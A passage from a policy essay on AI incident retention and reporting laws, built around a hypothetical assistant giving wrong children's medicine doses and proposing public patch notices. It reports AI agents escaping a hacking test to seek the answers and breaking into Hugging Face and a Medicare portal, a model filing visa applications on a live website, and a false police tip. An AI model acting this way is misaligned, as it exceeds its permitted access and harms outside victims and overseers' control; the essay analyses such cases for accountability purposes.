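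A very broad legal hold can force a vendor to keep chats that users have deleted, even if those users have nothing to do with the case. This happened in 2025, when *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted to know whether ChatGPT's answers contained their articles. On 13 May, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. These included chats deleted by users, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days. The order didn't affect ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu customers, or developers with zero-retention terms.

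OpenAI objected, and a district judge upheld the order in June. In October the court ended the general duty, effective 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified. In November the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that decision in January 2026. A vendor that keeps conversations for safety research therefore can't promise that nobody will use them for anything else.

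### Short retention with targeted holds

A better arrangement would be to delete most conversations fairly soon and keep the relevant ones when somebody reports a problem. The main difficulty is late reports. Incidents with self-driving cars took an average of 170 days to reach the AI Incident Database. If delays of that length followed an exponential distribution, in which longer waits become steadily rarer, the retention period would make a large difference:

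| How long the vendor keeps the text | Share of reports that arrive in time |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 16% |
| Six months | 66% |
| One year | 88% |
| Two years | 99% |

These figures are only a rough guide, because people who can report a chatbot's answer with a button will usually report it much sooner than a volunteer who learns of an incident from a news story. They suggest that keeping records for 30 days is too short without some other safeguard, and that extending retention from six months to two years would expose many private conversations to recover the last third of reports.

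A hold should cover the reported conversation, the version that produced it and the entries around it in the change record. The user or a regulator should be able to request one. Automated monitors could also trigger holds, but they would miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Each hold should have an end date, after which the vendor deletes the data unless an investigator renews the hold. The vendor should also log everyone who opens the held data.

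Investigators will also want to know how often other users received the same bad answer, and the vendor can estimate this without keeping everyone's conversations. A random 1 percent of the 600,000 dosage questions would give 6,000 questions with about 30 wrong answers. That would put the failure rate between roughly 1 in 300 and 1 in 140, which is precise enough to show that the fault was serious. From each sampled conversation, the vendor could keep only the child's weight, the medicine and its strength, the stated dose and the version code, and delete the rest.

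The hash chain lets a vendor check a conversation that is reported after the vendor has deleted it. The vendor would keep only the hash, the time and the version code, and the parent would keep the text. If the parent reported a wrong dose a year later, the vendor could hash the parent's copy and see whether the result matched the stored hash. If the conversation was short and predictable, somebody with the hash could guess the text and test the guess. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this, provided the parent's copy includes the number and the vendor deletes its own copy of the number. The method protects privacy well, but it helps only people who saved their conversations, and the vendor could not search the deleted text for parents who never reported anything.

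## Who must be told, what and when

A vendor could keep perfect records of the wrong doses and tell no one. Reporting laws are meant to prevent that, and several governments adopted or announced them in 2025 and 2026. Most of the American rules cover catastrophes or AI agents that escape their controls. They rarely apply to an assistant that gives bad advice, and they almost never require the vendor to explain how it fixed a fault.

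### The duties compared

The table shows the main duties as they stood in early December 2026.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | US federal demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Little effect before December 2027 | Voluntary, but linked to a binding duty | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Announced October 2026; no statute |
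| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Signatories with the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same as California | AI developers |
| Trigger | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law; disruption of critical infrastructure | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Same four kinds | Incidents involving the developer's models |
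| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Immediately |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Federal officials, through a process still in design in October |
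| Public access | No public register of reports | No public register of reports | Closed to records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Closed to records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Not specified |
| Must the report describe the patch? | Corrective action required, but the article doesn't specify a description | Yes, the response so far and any planned | No | No, unless the office adds this by rule | Not specified |

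The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Signing the Code gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's law define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the four kinds require that harm has occurred. In two of them, a person is hurt when someone steals or tampers with a model's weights or when the developer loses control of a model. In the third, a "catastrophic risk" materializes, meaning a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control. The fourth kind, in which a model deceives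 its developer, doesn't require harm.

A report in either state needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the incident arose from internal use. A developer could comply in four sentences without identifying the version or mentioning a fix. Both laws allow amended reports but don't require them. New York's office can adopt rules requiring follow-up reports after an incident, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

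All developers above the computing threshold must report, but only those with over $500 million in annual revenue face a civil penalty if they don't. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The bill text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets New York's maximum at $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

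New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state is still building the office that will receive the reports. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported its first full-time appointment in September. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

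The federal demand followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. As Hoefer recounts, the White House's Super Intelligence Force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm quickly. It put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. The next day, three federal agencies issued voluntary guidance that also invites companies to share near misses. Neither state law covers near misses unless the fourth trigger applies.

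Older laws fill some of the gaps. According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. A company that sees alarming behaviour in testing may still have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and nobody was hurt. Bills in Congress would change this, but none had become law by early December.

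### Two breaches by OpenAI's agents

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. They had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability and gone looking for the test's answers. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded that arguably no state law had required OpenAI to report the incident.

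Nobody had been physically hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception trigger could apply. Each of its conditions is open to dispute. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or may only have used every available means to finish the task. The test was designed to bring out hacking skills, but not an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is that the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can judge these points without the information a report is supposed to provide.

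California officials said the breach did not meet their reporting threshold, according to GovAI, while OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference, because its reporting triggers are the same as California's. The federal demand is broad enough to cover the breach, but it came almost three months later.

The other breach took longer to come out. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

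This case shows that a lower reporting threshold wouldn't ensure that victims are told. California's and New York's laws send reports to a state office, or to an emergency authority if lives are in danger. Neither requires the developer to tell the organisation whose computers its agent entered. Australia's own data-breach law requires whoever holds the data to give notice, but the holder can't do so if it doesn't know about the breach. A better rule would require the developer to tell the victim and the regulator at the same time.

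Even a strict reporting deadline starts only when the company discovers the incident. Anthropic detected its model's false July tip to the Philadelphia police only in late September, and the police learned it was false in early October. A 72-hour limit would have shortened the wait of more than two months by at most a week or two. Regulators should therefore ask when the incident happened, when the company found it and when it told the people affected. Regulators could then use long gaps between the first two dates to identify companies that aren't looking for incidents.

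### Would anyone have to report the wrong doses?

The vendor in the dosage example would not have to report anything in California or New York, because a wrong dose isn't a weapon, an unsupervised crime or an escape from control. Even 60 deaths would not change this, since the number of victims matters only when the model has done one of the listed things. The vendor might also fall outside both laws because its model was trained with less computing power than the threshold. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that a system's autonomy, tools and setting are a better guide to its danger than the computing power used to train it.

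A parent could still file a complaint through California's portal, which accepts confidential reports from the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. But the office must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's, and a wrong dose doesn't fit the form.

Article 73 probably wouldn't apply either, because it covers only high-risk systems. The Code is the most likely to require a report of the fault. If a child were seriously harmed and the assistant ran on a signatory's most powerful model, the signatory would have 15 days to report after learning of the model's involvement, or 10 if the child died. The report would have to cover the company's response, so it should mention the filter. But if all thirty parents had noticed the error in time, the vendor could patch the fault without telling any authority.

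The federal demand refers to incidents in general, which could include a wrong dose. But the task force has concentrated on breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, so a company could reasonably assume that the task force doesn't want reports about children's medicine.

American medical-device law would work much better, but it doesn't cover most general assistants because their vendors don't market them as medical devices. It requires a manufacturer to report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again, so near misses would count.

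### How other regulators lost sight of reports

Device reporting also shows how a good reporting rule can fail after the reports arrive. For about twenty years the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. This saved work, but the summaries went into a database that the public couldn't search. *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (Christina Jewett, Kaiser Health News, 2019) revealed that in 2016 the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden one. A surgeon who checked the public record would have thought staplers far more reliable than they were. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released millions of old reports.

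The summaries were reasonable, since nobody needs to read 10,000 nearly identical accounts, but the FDA was wrong to leave them out of the public count. An AI regulator could accept one summary for thousands of similar failures if it published the number of failures.

Published reports on automated cars have a different weakness because they can lack important details. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance, and it publishes the data. Under the original order, companies could ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla routinely withheld its accounts, while Waymo let the public read them. Outsiders can count crashes either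 way, but without the version they can't tell whether an update made the cars safer, and without the account it's hard to tell whether the software was at fault. Investigators need the same details for a hosted AI system.

Cloud computing offers a more encouraging precedent. Security teams track software flaws by public CVE numbers. For years, flaws in cloud services usually got no number because the vendor fixed them centrally and customers had nothing to install. As a result, customers often never learned that their data had been at risk. In June 2024, Microsoft said it would publish numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to act, and Google Cloud made a similar commitment that November.

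The argument for a public record is stronger for a hosted assistant than for a cloud service. A cloud customer may have nothing to do after a repair, but a parent who copied a wrong dose from the assistant last week still needs to throw away the note on the fridge. A public identifier would also let the thirty parents, the vendor and the regulator link their reports to the same fault. The commitments by Microsoft and Google show that publication is feasible, but they are voluntary and cover only critical security flaws, so they don't show that companies would also publish embarrassing mistakes.

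The FDA also has a procedure for AI devices that change. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what the risks are. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other changes may need a separate review.

A vendor could commit in advance to how it will test each kind of patch, so that it can't pick an easier test after seeing the results. For example, it might promise to run at least 1,600 replays after any change to medical answers, half of them reworded, and to count refusals separately. The vendor wouldn't need to list every future patch, which few could do for a general assistant, and no regulator should have to approve an urgent filter.

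### Reports from researchers and employees

People outside the company find many faults first, but often have nowhere useful to report them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) studied how 264 AI vendors handle vulnerability reports. Of these, 46 explained how to report AI problems, 115 had a reporting channel but no guidance about AI, 96 had no channel that the researchers could find, and 7 refused AI reports. Vendors without AI guidance may still accept such reports. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, doesn't mention AI flaws in its policy but has patched some.

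Even the vendors that mention AI tend to exclude the failures most likely to hurt ordinary users. This table gives some of the counts:

| Kind of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
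| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

A wrong dose would fall into the last row or under harmful output. The vendors' reasons are partly sound. A bounty programme pays for flaws that an engineer can fix, and according to OpenAI's policy, model safety problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". OpenAI and seven others send such reports to a separate channel without a reward, which also avoids some junk reports of the kind that overwhelmed curl.

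Five vendors cited lack of reproducibility as a reason for exclusion. Reproducibility is a poor test for a fault that occurs once in 200 answers, and a worse one for a fault the vendor has already patched. Under a fairer policy, the reporter would supply the conversation identifier and the vendor would check its own log. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track safety problems through a dedicated channel.

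Researchers also risk a lawsuit or a closed account. Safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith. Piao and colleagues found this promise in 67 percent of the policies that mention AI and 18 percent of those that don't. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer-crime law. But its policy concerns security flaws, and a wrong dose isn't obviously one. The policy also can't stop a vendor from suing or closing the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that AI companies promise to do neither.

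The law could make that protection general. It should cover people who use their own accounts, leave other users' data alone, avoid damaging the service and give the vendor time to respond before publishing an exploit. Someone who asks an assistant 600 questions about children's medicine poses no threat and shouldn't need permission.

Employees know about the patches that outsiders miss. SB 53 forbids all frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but only if those employees are responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. SB 53 would not help an engineer who knew that the dosage filter had left the model unchanged.

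Aviation has a broader system. Since 1976, American pilots and others have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before anyone else sees the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Candour is also less risky because NASA can't fine anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studied nine industries and found that few reporting systems work well for both learning from mistakes and punishing them, because the threat of a fine deters voluntary reports. It suggests a separate system for each purpose.

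Aviation reporting also shows why several channels are worth having. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of aviation workers. Air traffic staff contributed 7 percent of all reports of aircraft collisions with wildlife and added information to another 7 percent from other sources. An AI scheme could similarly combine an engineer's account of a patch with a parent's account of the system's answer, if both carried the same fault identifier.

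A reporting system can protect the reporter's identity and still make the fault public. NASA publishes its reports with the names removed. California and New York keep the whole report from the public, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even California's governor and legislators may receive reports with claimed trade secrets removed.

### A public change notice

Lawmakers could fill the largest gap in these laws by requiring vendors to publish a short notice within seven days of patching a failure that has hurt somebody, or probably would if it recurred. The notice would state what went wrong, what kind of fix the vendor made and how the patched system did when the vendor retested it. Seven days is realistic, since OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each explained a prominent failure within about four days once users complained loudly enough.

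For the dosage example, the notice might look like this:

| Part of the notice | Content |
|---|---|
| Failure | Gave doses that were far too high for a children's liquid medicine, in about 1 of 200 answers |
| Versions and dates | Affected M14-P203-F87; replaced by M14-P203-F88, with the time of the change |
| Kind of fix | Filter on questions; model unchanged |
| Retest, reported wording | 0 wrong doses in 1,600; all answers suggested asking a pharmacist |
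| Retest, rewordings | 8 wrong doses in 1,600 |
| Advice to users | Check any dose the assistant gave you against the label or with a pharmacist |

The last retest line would matter most, because it would show any reader that the fault remains and give the vendor a good reason to finish the repair. Without it, the vendor could write "we have fixed this issue" when the patch works for only one wording. Matias and Zhang point out that no standards yet exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents, so a regulator would have to specify how many replays to run and how to choose the rewordings. Otherwise vendors could choose tests that their patches were sure to pass.

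Notices would also help investigators judge reports that never led to one. In the earlier example, a disputed report still had a 34 percent chance of being true after 600 clean answers, because there was an even chance of a silent patch. Suppose that vendors published notices for nine out of ten patches that would otherwise be silent. If the week allowed for a notice had passed without one by the time of the test, the same 600 clean answers would lower the probability to about 7 percent. Vendors who complied would therefore gain a defence against faked screenshots.

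Vendors will object that notices help attackers, which is a serious problem when a model has given useful instructions for a weapon and the only fix is narrow. In such cases the regulator should get the full notice within seven days, while the public gets only the date and general subject. The vendor would publish the rest after a general fix or 90 days, a period security researchers commonly give software companies. If publication would still be dangerous then, the regulator could extend the delay for a stated reason.

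However, a vendor should publish as soon as it can when a failure endangers users and is of no use to an attacker. Nobody gains by exploiting a wrong dose, and delay can do harm. If the filter missed one in ten of the assistant's roughly 140 wrong doses a day, about 100 more would reach parents in the week before the notice.

Companies also fear that a notice will be used against them in court. Under American evidence rules, a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective. But that rule may not cover the notice's description of the failure, and a public notice could alert people who didn't know they had a claim. FDA rules state that a device report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused harm. An AI law could use similar wording, but it shouldn't bar injured families from using the facts. GovAI recommends pilot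 schemes that protect companies which report early and candidly. These schemes might reduce fines for the late discovery of a fault without limiting compensation claims.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that broad definitions could produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost. The forum represents Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which would have to write the notices, but its point is fair, because a notice for every patch to every awkward answer would be useless. The proposed rule counts patches instead of complaints, so thirty reports from parents would lead to one notice. Vendors could list minor patches in a monthly summary with public totals.

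The forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses. Its members have shared safety information under an agreement since March 2025, and it reports concrete security improvements. But the agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats to models and dangerous capabilities, so an ordinary medical error would not fit easily. The companies also share the information among themselves, which leaves parents and most regulators uninformed.

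The forum warns persuasively that companies will guess or delay if a law demands a root cause too early. The notice avoids this problem because the vendor already knows what it changed, can retest a short question in a day or two, and can add the cause later. For a long agent run that people must grade by hand, the first notice could give the date of the retest instead of the result.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection. The notice doesn't reveal weights, training data or the filter's rules, and a code such as F88 gives a competitor nothing to copy. SB 53 already lets developers remove secrets from the safety documents they must publish, but they must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. A notice could follow the same rule, except that the vendor should never be able to withhold the date, the version code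 or the kind of fix. The car-crash reports show that little information remains when companies can withhold such details.

The hardest problem is that vendors may evade the reporting rules. A vendor could call its patch a routine improvement, claim that nobody would have been hurt, or avoid looking for failures. Testing the system daily with a panel of questions might reveal an unannounced change, and an auditor could compare the published notices with the vendor's internal change record. GovAI also wants developers to plan repairs and regulators to check that they carry them out. But some patches would stay hidden, particularly narrow ones on subjects nobody was testing. The penalty for a missing notice should therefore be much larger than the embarrassment of publishing one, and California's maximum of $1 million would mean little to a company with billions in revenue.
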